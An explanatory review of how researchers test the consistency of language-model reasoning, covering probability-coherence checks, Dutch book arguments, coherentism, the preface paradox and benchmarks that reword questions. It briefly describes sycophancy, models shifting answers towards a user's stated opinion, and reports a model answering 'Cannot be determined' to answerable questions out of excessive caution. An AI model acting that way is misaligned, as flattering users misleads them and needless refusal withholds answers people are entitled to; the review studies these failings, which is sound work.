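# Consistency of AI reasoning: how it is tested and whether it withstands expert scrutiny

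## What consistency means and why it is tested

A set of answers is consistent if all of them could be true together. Probabilities are consistent if they obey the rules of probability, and preferences are consistent if they obey the rules of rational choice: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates inconsistency with the example of an AI system that gives the Democratic candidate a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gives the Republican candidate a 60% chance as well. Either forecast could be sensible on its own, but they cannot both be right, because only one candidate can win and the two chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Researchers test for consistency because they can detect such a contradiction without waiting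 for the election.

### Models, benchmarks and answer keys

The systems tested are language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. A model builds its reply piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers who test consistency often ask the model each question in a new session with no record of the others, as when different people ask about the same matter.

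A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are its reasoning text, which many papers call the "chain of thought". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) links the extra computing power used for these steps to particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems solve some very hard problems but fail at some simpler ones. A high score on difficult questions therefore does not establish that a model's answers are consistent with one another.

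Such scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Most benchmarks have an answer key, a list of correct answers. One multiple-choice question in the benchmark MMLU asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer in the key is "appeal to ignorance", so a program can mark the reply immediately. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use this question to show that a correct answer may reveal little about a model's reasoning, because the model could have memorised the definition. They also cite audits that found ambiguous questions and incorrect answer keys in existing benchmarks. Correcting these errors can change the scores and even the ranking of models.

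### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A benchmark with an answer key measures accuracy. Papers on AI reasoning also cover four other properties, whose names are often confused.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer matches the correct one | Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra" |
| Consistency | Answers to related questions could all be true together | The model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and an 80% chance of getting through the group stage |
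| Stability | The same question brings the same answer again | Five separate requests for tomorrow's chance of rain all return 30% |
| Faithfulness | The reasoning text reflects the process that produced the answer | The reasoning text rests on a calculation, and changing a number in it changes the answer |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the answers are right | Of 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 are right |

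Correct answers never contradict one another, so a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. But a perfectly consistent model can still be inaccurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are worthless even though they are perfectly consistent with one another.

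A good accuracy score does not rule out contradictions either, because accuracy is measured one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace several well-known failings of language models to judging answers this way. One is sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers towards the user's stated opinion. Each reply may read well, and the fault shows only when someone compares the replies to two users who asked the same question but expressed different opinions.

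People probably mistake stability for consistency more often than any other property, partly because some papers use one word for both. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports a "consistency rate", the share of problems on which a model gave the same answer in all three runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the rate was 93.6% on 203 logic problems in the basic set-up. This rate shows how much chance affects the answers, but not whether the answers to different problems agree.

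Andrews and Sarkar measured both properties in one experiment. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events in a stock's next-day return. They asked each question in a separate session and ran the full set five times. In 95% of cases the answer was identical all five times, yet the forecasts still conflicted with one another. Averaging the five runs helped only modestly because the answers varied so little. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall in the price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, which should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

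*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines calibration as how well a model's confidence scores match the correctness of its answers. Among all answers the model gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can meet this standard even when its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that gets 40% of a test right and gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that test. A model can also pass a calibration test while giving high confidence to two mutually exclusive answers.

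Matta and colleagues looked for contradictions of this kind with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step once told the director's name, so confidence in the whole question should never exceed confidence in the second step. They measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. A reasoning model from the Qwen family violated the rule on 31% of the questions. They acknowledge that agreement among samples may be an imperfect gauge of a model's confidence, which could account for some of the violations. When the model stated its confidence as a number instead, the rate fell to 4.9%, but this was no improvement, because the model reported near-certainty about almost everything, which left little room for violations. A low count of contradictions may simply mean that the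 answers carry little information.

Pres and colleagues note that scoring calibration requires an outside source of correct answers, but most forms of consistency can be tested using only the model's own answers and a rule that connects them.

A model's reasoning text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. For example, if the text gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, a higher income should change the decision. If such changes make no difference, the text is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Faithful text can still contain bad reasoning, so Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity, which requires the steps to be correct.

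The term "self-consistency" is another source of confusion because it has several meanings. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as the name of a method for getting better answers. The method samples several reasoning texts for one question and keeps the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rationale that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. This majority vote does not compare answers to different questions, and it selects a wrong answer if the model gives that answer most of the time. Newer papers use the term differently. Pres and colleagues use it for any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs, which is close to consistency as defined above. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses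 it for agreement between a model's output and the same model's later evaluation of that output.

### Where no answer key exists

Consistency matters most where there is no reliable answer key, since marking answers against a key is usually the more direct test. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) started from the hardest case, in which the model is better at the task than the people evaluating it. They proposed checking whether the model's answers obey rules that people can verify. Each check consists of a set of related questions and a rule that any correct answers to them must satisfy. In symbols, if the questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, then the correct answers must stand in a relation Q, and the check is whether the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) do so too.

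Their example is football. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least 50% to survive the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, although nobody can tell in advance which. Paleka and colleagues later worked with ten rules for probabilities, among them these:

- The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
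- If A implies B, then A cannot be the more probable: P(A) ≤ P(B).
- The probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both: P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B).

They also put a size on each violation, using the profit that a bettor could lock in against the model's figures.

Consistency checks are an obvious way to evaluate long-range forecasts, because the outcomes will come too late for anyone who has to decide now. Researchers can instead test a model on past events, but Paleka and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The outcomes may be in the model's training data, and some kinds of event have no suitable precedent, as with questions about pandemics before 2020. The team therefore also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them, which researchers could apply years before the outcomes are known.

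Waiting does not settle philosophical questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) deal with questions that have no practically verifiable answer and rest heavily on argument, such as those in decision theory or about the risks of advanced AI. They write that models are typically worse at such tasks because training depends on reliable feedback. In one check, they ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together, which cannot be higher. They consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good indicator that the model's reasoning on that set cannot be trusted by default. Open research questions raise a similar difficulty, since an answer key would exist only if someone had already done the research.

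Legal decisions lack an answer key for other reasons. People disagree about the right outcome, and once a court has jailed a suspect, nobody can find out whether he would have offended again on bail. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was sometimes more likely to grant bail when they added crimes to the suspect's record.

Consistency checks can reveal errors even in a model that is stronger than its examiner. No human can reliably grade the individual judgments of a chess program that plays better than all humans, but the rules of chess supply a test that a beginner can understand. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change either side's chances, so the program's evaluation should not change either. Fluri and colleagues applied this test to the program Leela Chess Zero with 200,000 generated positions. On the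 program's scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. With a related check, the researchers found a position from a master-level game in which the program put Black's winning chances at 68%, recommended a move, and put them at 0% once Black had played it.

### What an expert reader adds

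All of these checks compare outputs, so a model that relies on the same false assumption every time will pass them because its answers agree. An expert reads the argument itself and looks for weak steps, such as a case that a proof leaves out or a word that changes its meaning halfway through. Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning text valid when each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps fit both one another and the conclusion. A single bad step matters even if the final answer is right, since someone may reuse it. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical verification where it is possible, as with arithmetic or formal proofs (written in a language that lets a program check every step), and treat marking against a rubric as weaker evidence.

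Expert reading also works in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, where, according to the research group Epoch AI, conclusions are often contested but people can still judge the quality of an individual argument. Cooper and colleagues built one of their benchmarks on such judgments. The work is slow. For one validation set of roughly 50 arguments, four to six people rated each argument independently, and the group then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Andrews and Sarkar, by comparison, collected 365,100 responses from 15 models and could score them for consistency by computer. Automatic scoring can handle far more responses, but comparing answers cannot reveal some of the errors that experts can find.

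The evidence on AI reasoning includes controlled experiments and expert review. In the experiments, researchers reword questions, ask logically related ones, or have models judge their own work. Expert review ranges from blind refereeing of AI-written proofs to audits of results after their release. Researchers also try to make models more consistent and study how reliable a model's reasoning must be before other researchers can build on it.

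## What inconsistency can and cannot prove

A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, because correct answers would all obey the rule being checked. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets two different totals knows that at least one is wrong before finding the mistake.

The proof depends on the rule applying to the questions, and small differences in wording can make it fail. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write many of their linked questions, then had a model reject sets that did not fit the intended logic, such as those with a "negation" that was not quite the opposite of the original question. In one question they reprint from the forecasting site Metaculus, about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars, the title gives the deadline as before 2030, but the detailed conditions allow a landing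 up to 31 December 2030. Two forecasts could differ and both be right if one followed the title and the other followed the conditions.

### A minimum error rate

Counting contradictions gives a lower limit on the number of wrong answers. The unit here is the question family, a group of questions that differ in wording but have logically linked answers. Suppose a test has N families of k questions each, with no question in two families, and a share d of the families contains a contradiction. Each of those dN families has at least one wrong answer, and the test has kN answers in all, so:

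error rate ≥ dN / kN = d/k

For example, asking 1,000 questions, each worded five ways, produces 5,000 answers. If 200 of the questions get contradictory answers, at least 200 of the 5,000 answers (4%) are wrong.

The true error rate may be far higher than this lower limit, which counts only one error per contradictory family and none in the other 800 families, where the model may have given the same wrong answer five times. If the questions in a family are equivalent and have yes/no answers, a contradictory family contains both a yes and a no, so at least one answer in it is right and the overall error rate cannot exceed 1 − d/k. In the example, the error rate is between 4% and 96%.

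The minimum error rate can be higher, depending on how the answers split. If a model answers three of five equivalent questions one way and two the other way, at least two answers are wrong, whichever side is right. If all 200 contradictory families split like this, the minimum error rate doubles to 8%.

Probabilities need different treatment because neither outcome refutes a forecast of 60%. Contradictory forecasts can still show the minimum size of the error. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the total is 20 percentage points too high. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 20 points, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more.

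### The betting argument

The best-known argument that probabilities should obey such rules uses bets. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it central to his account of probability in *La prévision* (1937). If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, someone who thinks the event 60% likely should regard 60 cents as a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling.

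Now suppose this person gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance. A bettor sells her a ticket on each, for $1.20 in total. At most one candidate can win, so the tickets pay back at most $1, and she loses at least 20 cents. If a third candidate wins, she loses the whole $1.20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It is a form of arbitrage, because the bettor profits whoever wins.

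Probabilities that are too low have the same effect. Someone who gives an event 40% and its opposite 40% would sell the two tickets for 80 cents and then have to pay $1 on one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that a Dutch book exists whenever betting prices break the basic rules of probability. Under these rules, no probability is negative, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the rules allow no Dutch book, given certain restrictions on the bets. The argument needs this result because obeying the rules would have little point if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to a sure loss.

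Critics object that a guaranteed loss on paper may never happen, because people can refuse to bet and many will never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit them. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that someone with inconsistent prices could just as well make a guaranteed profit, if somebody foolishly bought both 60-cent tickets from them. To repair the argument, he assumes that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. A consistent person would then accept that offer too, so inconsistency no longer brings an advantage.

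A language model has no money to lose, so an argument about accuracy may be more convincing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better. If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, one forecast will miss by 0.4 and the other by 0.6 whatever happens, for a score of (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 would guarantee a score of 0.25. The inconsistent pair is therefore certain to score worse than an alternative that anyone can work out in advance, although that alternative may also be a poor forecast.

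### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Betting at fixed prices can reveal a contradiction but cannot measure it, because a bettor who can trade any number of tickets can make unlimited money from the smallest inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues get round this with an imaginary market maker, a trader who quotes prices to everyone and changes them as people trade. A scoring rule, which is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known, determines the profit. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast p scores ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. A bettor who moves the price from the model's forecast F to a new value p earns the difference between the two scores:

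- ln p − ln F if the event happens;
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F) if it does not.

The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices. The guaranteed profit for any choice of prices is the total profit on all the linked questions in the worst logically possible outcome. V is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

When the prices are 0.6 on A and 0.6 on not A, the bettor does best by moving both to 0.5. If A happens, the bettor loses 0.182 on the first question (ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182) but gains 0.223 on the second (ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223), having lowered the price of something that didn't happen. The total is ln(0.25/0.24), or about 0.041, and by symmetry it is the same if A does not happen. On the paper's scale, this is a guaranteed profit of about 4 cents. It is smaller than the 20 cents in the betting example because the prices now move against the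 bettor.

For any pair of forecasts on A and not A, the formula is:

V = −2 ln( √[F(A) × (1 − F(not A))] + √[(1 − F(A)) × F(not A)] )

Much the same method applies when a model gives different answers to two wordings of one question. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.4, the bettor does best by moving both prices to 0.555, which guarantees a profit of 0.095. Conditional forecasts need the added convention that a bet on B given A is called off and counts as zero if A does not happen.

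Measuring violations as profits puts all ten of the paper's rules on one scale, so researchers can add up violations of different kinds. The logarithmic rule also gives more weight to disagreements near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite miss the correct total of 1 by 0.10, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. But in the second pair, the forecast for the opposite is 1%, while the forecast for the event implies 11%, eleven times as much. V is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

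The paper also defines a frequentist metric, which addresses the problem of chance variation. If an election model gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, nobody would throw it away for that, yet strictly speaking the two figures conflict. The arbitrage metric needs a cut-off to deal with such cases, and Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01, roughly the value for two rival parties whose chances add up to 110%. The frequentist metric ties the tolerance to a statistical model. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often an event occurred. Even with a perfect simulator, the reported share would vary around the true probability p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For an event and its opposite, the metric compares the gap with this kind of variation:

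v = |F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √[F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A))]

The formula here leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues assume a forecaster who runs 400 simulations, and they count a violation when the gap is larger than 99% of such forecasters would produce. This gives a threshold of 0.129. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 have a value of 0.2/√0.48, or about 0.29, so they count as a violation.

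| Forecasts for A and not A | Total | Arbitrage metric (threshold 0.01) | Frequentist metric (threshold 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The two metrics agree on which of these pairs to reject. But the figure of 400 simulations is an assumption about an imaginary forecaster, and Paleka and colleagues did not estimate how much any particular model's answers vary. A model with very erratic answers could cross the threshold by chance. Its answers would still conflict, but simply averaging several runs might be enough to resolve the conflict.

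### Consistent answers can all be false

A model can pass many consistency checks with answers that contain no information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes their tests for negation, for rewording and for one rule about conditional probabilities. Applying all ten of their rules to this forecaster gives seven passes. It fails the three that require multiplying probabilities or adding the probabilities of events that exclude each other. For instance, if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%.

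Adding rules will catch this forecaster, but no rule will catch the imaginary one who is certain that every share price will rise by 150%, because those forecasts are consistent, though worthless. Philosophers have long raised the same difficulty against coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two forms of the objection. The first is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. The second is that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it, just as two novelists could write consistent histories of the same imaginary war that disagree on every battle.

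Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations. AI tests can do something similar by including some questions whose answers are known. Another reply, from Paleka and colleagues, is that passing many different checks is probably difficult without a consistent picture of the world. This seems plausible for models not trained to pass the checks, though a consistent picture can still be false.

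### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement sometimes makes a claim more credible. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, but the witnesses are very unlikely to have all invented the same story. In this debate, "coherence" means mutual support or agreement, which requires more than obeying the rules of probability.

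Agreement among independent witnesses supports a claim only if their individual reports have some value as evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent report raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if each witness is equally likely to report the claim whether or not it is true, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 1 to 9 however many witnesses agree. Olsson proved in 2002 that this holds in general for independent reports that have no value individually.

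Independence matters just as much, because a witness who copies another adds no evidence. Five answers from the same model come from the same training, so they are more like copies than like the reports of five strangers. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent witnesses.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, even when the sources are credible and independent. They found pairs of three-statement sets in which the more probable set depends on how reliable the sources are. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a separate proof in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005).

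Under a measure of coherence proposed by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, more coherent reports can be less likely to be true. The measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so agreement on something surprising counts as especially coherent. If two witnesses of the kind described above agree on a claim with a starting probability of 10%, the coherence of their reports is 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10, and the claim's probability rises to 50%. If they agree on a claim that started at 50%, the coherence is only 2, but the probability rises to 90%.

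Some philosophers reply that comparisons like this are unfair because the claims have different starting probabilities, and that a proper test should hold more things equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that this could make coherence a sign of truth by definition, since each added condition leaves less room for counterexamples. A more modest reply is that coherence may be a useful but fallible guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures of coherence.

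Contradictions are still a sign of error despite these results, because the impossibility proofs concern what follows when statements fit together well. If statements cannot all be true, at least one is false, whether or not the sources are independent and whichever measure is used.

### The preface paradox

It is less clear that someone who holds contradictory beliefs is reasoning badly. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. He now believes each statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false, so his beliefs cannot all be true. Yet he has good reason to believe each statement, and his earlier mistakes give him good reason to believe what he wrote in the preface. As *The preface paradox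 dissolved* (1987) describes the problem, he seems to have a duty to give up a belief that he has a right to keep.

Makinson's own tentative reply was that the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational. The whole set is not, and the author would have to change something to make it so. Makinson admitted that this conclusion was perhaps unwelcome, and it leaves the author without advice on what to change. Dropping the preface would make him overconfident, and he has no reason to give up one statement in the book rather than another.

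Much of the difficulty disappears if the author states probabilities. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and he is 99% sure of each. The chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so he should be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. These figures are consistent. The difficulty returns when he treats "99% sure" as plain belief and then combines the 300 beliefs into one. Makinson similarly concluded in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) that combining uncertain conclusions into one is unreliable.

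The same reasoning shows when the paradox can justify inconsistency in a model's claims. If k statements cannot all be true, the doubts about them must add up to at least 100%, so the average confidence in them can be no higher than 1 − 1/k. For 301 statements the limit is about 99.7%, so an author can be nearly sure of each one. For two statements it is 50%. A model may therefore reasonably write a long report and warn that it probably contains mistakes, but the paradox does not justify being 90% sure of both a claim and its opposite.

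### The cost of checking everything

Checking whether a large set of probabilities is consistent can take an enormous amount of computation. Ten yes/no events can turn out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The probabilities are consistent if 100% can be divided among these combinations in a way that matches every stated figure. With 300 events, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid listing them all, but the general problem, known as probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

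Another limit is that perfect consistency is too much to ask of any reasoner, human or machine. The rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth, and no general procedure can decide whether a given sentence is one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books points out, someone with no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may reasonably assign it a probability of 50%, even though this exposes them to bets that guarantee a loss. A mathematician who assigns 50% to an unproved conjecture is in much the same position.

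Researchers avoid most of the problem by testing small families of questions whose logic is simple. A model that cannot settle a deep question in mathematics should still give an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100%. One violation proves an error, so researchers do not need to examine the whole set. But a clean result on small families does not prove that the whole set is consistent. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning the same post. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, since they add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%. A researcher who tested only pairs would miss the contradiction.

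Cost also limits how many rules researchers can apply. Paleka and colleagues calculated that adjusting one forecast under all ten of their rules would take 49 calls to a model. Adjusting the forecasts used in that adjustment as well, and so on for four levels, would take 49⁴ calls, or nearly 5.8 million. They estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2 cents for a single level. They suggest instead drawing a few rules at random for each question, or having another model look for the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail.

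## Experiments that reword the same question

When researchers know the correct answers, they can tell which of two contradictory answers is wrong. They can also run controlled experiments that change only the form of the question, while the facts and the correct answer stay the same. If the model's answer changes, either the new form or chance caused the change. To reduce the effect of chance, researchers ask each version many times or set the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word.

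### Logically equivalent questions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, a benchmark of 1,750 questions grouped into 350 families, each with a base question and four rewritings. There are 50 families for each of seven kinds of reasoning, including syllogisms, nested negations and common fallacies. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

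One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The table shows its four rewritings and, for each kind of rewriting, the percentage of families in which two OpenAI models got both the base question and the rewriting right.

| Rewriting | Example | Correct answer | GPT-5.4-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes | 72.4% | 98.6% |
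| Double negation | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes | 84.6% | 98.0% |
| Negation flip | "Is the ground not wet?" | No | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A", which means the same thing. Two other kinds of rewriting apply to fewer families. De Morgan's laws turn "it is false that the shop sells tea or coffee" into "the shop sells no tea and no coffee". Quantifier rewriting replaces words such as "all" and "some", so "every student passed" becomes "no student failed".

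A family counts as consistent only if all five answers match the answer key. This is stricter than the usual meaning of consistency, because five wrong but compatible answers would also fail. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini use no reasoning text by default, so Gu and Chen tested each model with reasoning off and at high effort.

| Model | Accuracy on base questions | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
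| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The minimum error rate derived in the previous section applies here, because a family fails only if at least one of its five answers is wrong. GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 of the 350 families (39.7%), so at least 139 of its 1,750 answers (7.9%) were wrong. The results for each kind of rewriting imply an actual error rate of about 9%, so most failed families contained a single error. Testing only the base questions would have given an error rate of 1%.

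The gap between 98.9% and 60.3% looks larger than it should, because the first figure requires one correct answer and the second requires five. A model that randomly got 2% of its answers wrong would pass only about 90% of the families. Comparing kinds of rewriting is fairer. GPT-5.4-mini failed 1.3% of the families on the passive-voice version and 27.6% on the contrapositive, so changing the logical form caused far more failures than changing the phrasing. Other models didn't all show this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.0% on the passive voice and 92.8% on contrapositives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower on the passive voice than on contrapositives.

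### The mixed effect of more reasoning

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by 25 points. Prompting the model to think step by step raised it by only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

GPT-5.4's overall score was the same at high reasoning effort as with reasoning off, because a large gain cancelled out a large loss. On nested negations, such as "it is not true that it is not the case that cats are mammals", the share of consistent families rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 questions in this category with reasoning off and to 119 at high effort, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. Without this category, high effort would have raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%, slightly above o4-mini's score on the full test.

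Gu and Chen attribute the fall to excessive caution. Some of that caution may have a basis in logic. Modern logic treats "all unicorns have horns" as true even if there are no unicorns, so it does not follow that some unicorn has a horn. A model that applies this convention strictly would answer "Cannot be determined" where everyday reasoning gives "Yes". But GPT-5.4 did not apply it consistently. It declined to answer 24 of the 50 base questions but only 5 of their contrapositives, so in at least 19 families it treated only one version as answerable.

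### Changing the answer options

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the answer options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, did this with 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. They made 26 versions of each question, all containing the correct option, by shuffling the options, replacing a wrong option with "none of the above", or offering only the correct option and one wrong one.

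GPT-4o (2024) scored 85% on the original questions, but it got all 26 versions right for only 73% of them. MedLlama3, a small model trained on medical text, dropped much further, from 74% to 18%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 11 points to 55 under the stricter test. To account for such drops, Cavalin and colleagues propose multiplying the score on the original questions by 1 minus the drop. This gives GPT-4o 0.85 × 0.88, or about 75%, and MedLlama3 0.74 × 0.44, or about 33%.

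The stricter score again overstates the problem somewhat. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each version would get all 26 right only 77% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 90% across the versions, higher than its original score, partly because some versions had fewer wrong options. Still, occasional random errors cannot explain MedLlama3's result. It averaged 69% across the versions, so for most questions it picked the right answer from some sets of options and not from others.

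### Adding an irrelevant sentence

A reworded question may differ slightly in meaning from the original. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) avoid this by leaving the question intact and putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, they say that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then compare the two sets. They call the result cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

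For multiple-choice questions, let *p* be the share of original answers that pick a given option and *q* the share that pick it after an added sentence. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size, the score is:

C3 = 1 − ½ × the sum of (p − q)² over all options

If a model picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the added sentences change this to 50% each, C3 is 1 − ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91. If it always picks A without the added sentences and always B with them, C3 is 0. Oddly, a model that guesses at random in both conditions scores 1, because its spread of answers does not change. A simpler version of the score, which counts how often an original answer matches one given after an added sentence, avoids this problem. It predicted correctness about as well as C3 on the one test where the researchers tried both.

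In the test where the researchers checked accuracy, the added sentences did not change it on average, so a benchmark score would not have revealed their effect. They did change individual answers, and the model was more often wrong on the questions where its answers changed. The table gives the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher C3 than one it usually gets wrong, averaged over 16 models. A value of 0.5 would mean C3 carries no information about correctness. The last column gives the same figure for the simpler method of repeating the question unchanged and measuring how often the answers agree.

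| Test | C3 | Repeating the question |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 did better on all six tests, but repeating the question already provided most of the information. The models' stated confidence was close to useless, at 0.49 to 0.54. Even random web text worked fairly well as the added material, scoring 0.801 on the short factual questions.

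Wu and colleagues also plotted C3 against release date for 26 models, the newest being GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded from the rising scores that models are becoming more credible. The evidence is thin, because the plot covers only the statistics test, where C3 was least informative about whether an answer was right. That test also had a cluster of questions on which the models gave the same wrong answer with or without the added sentence. The plot does suggest that newer models are less easily distracted.

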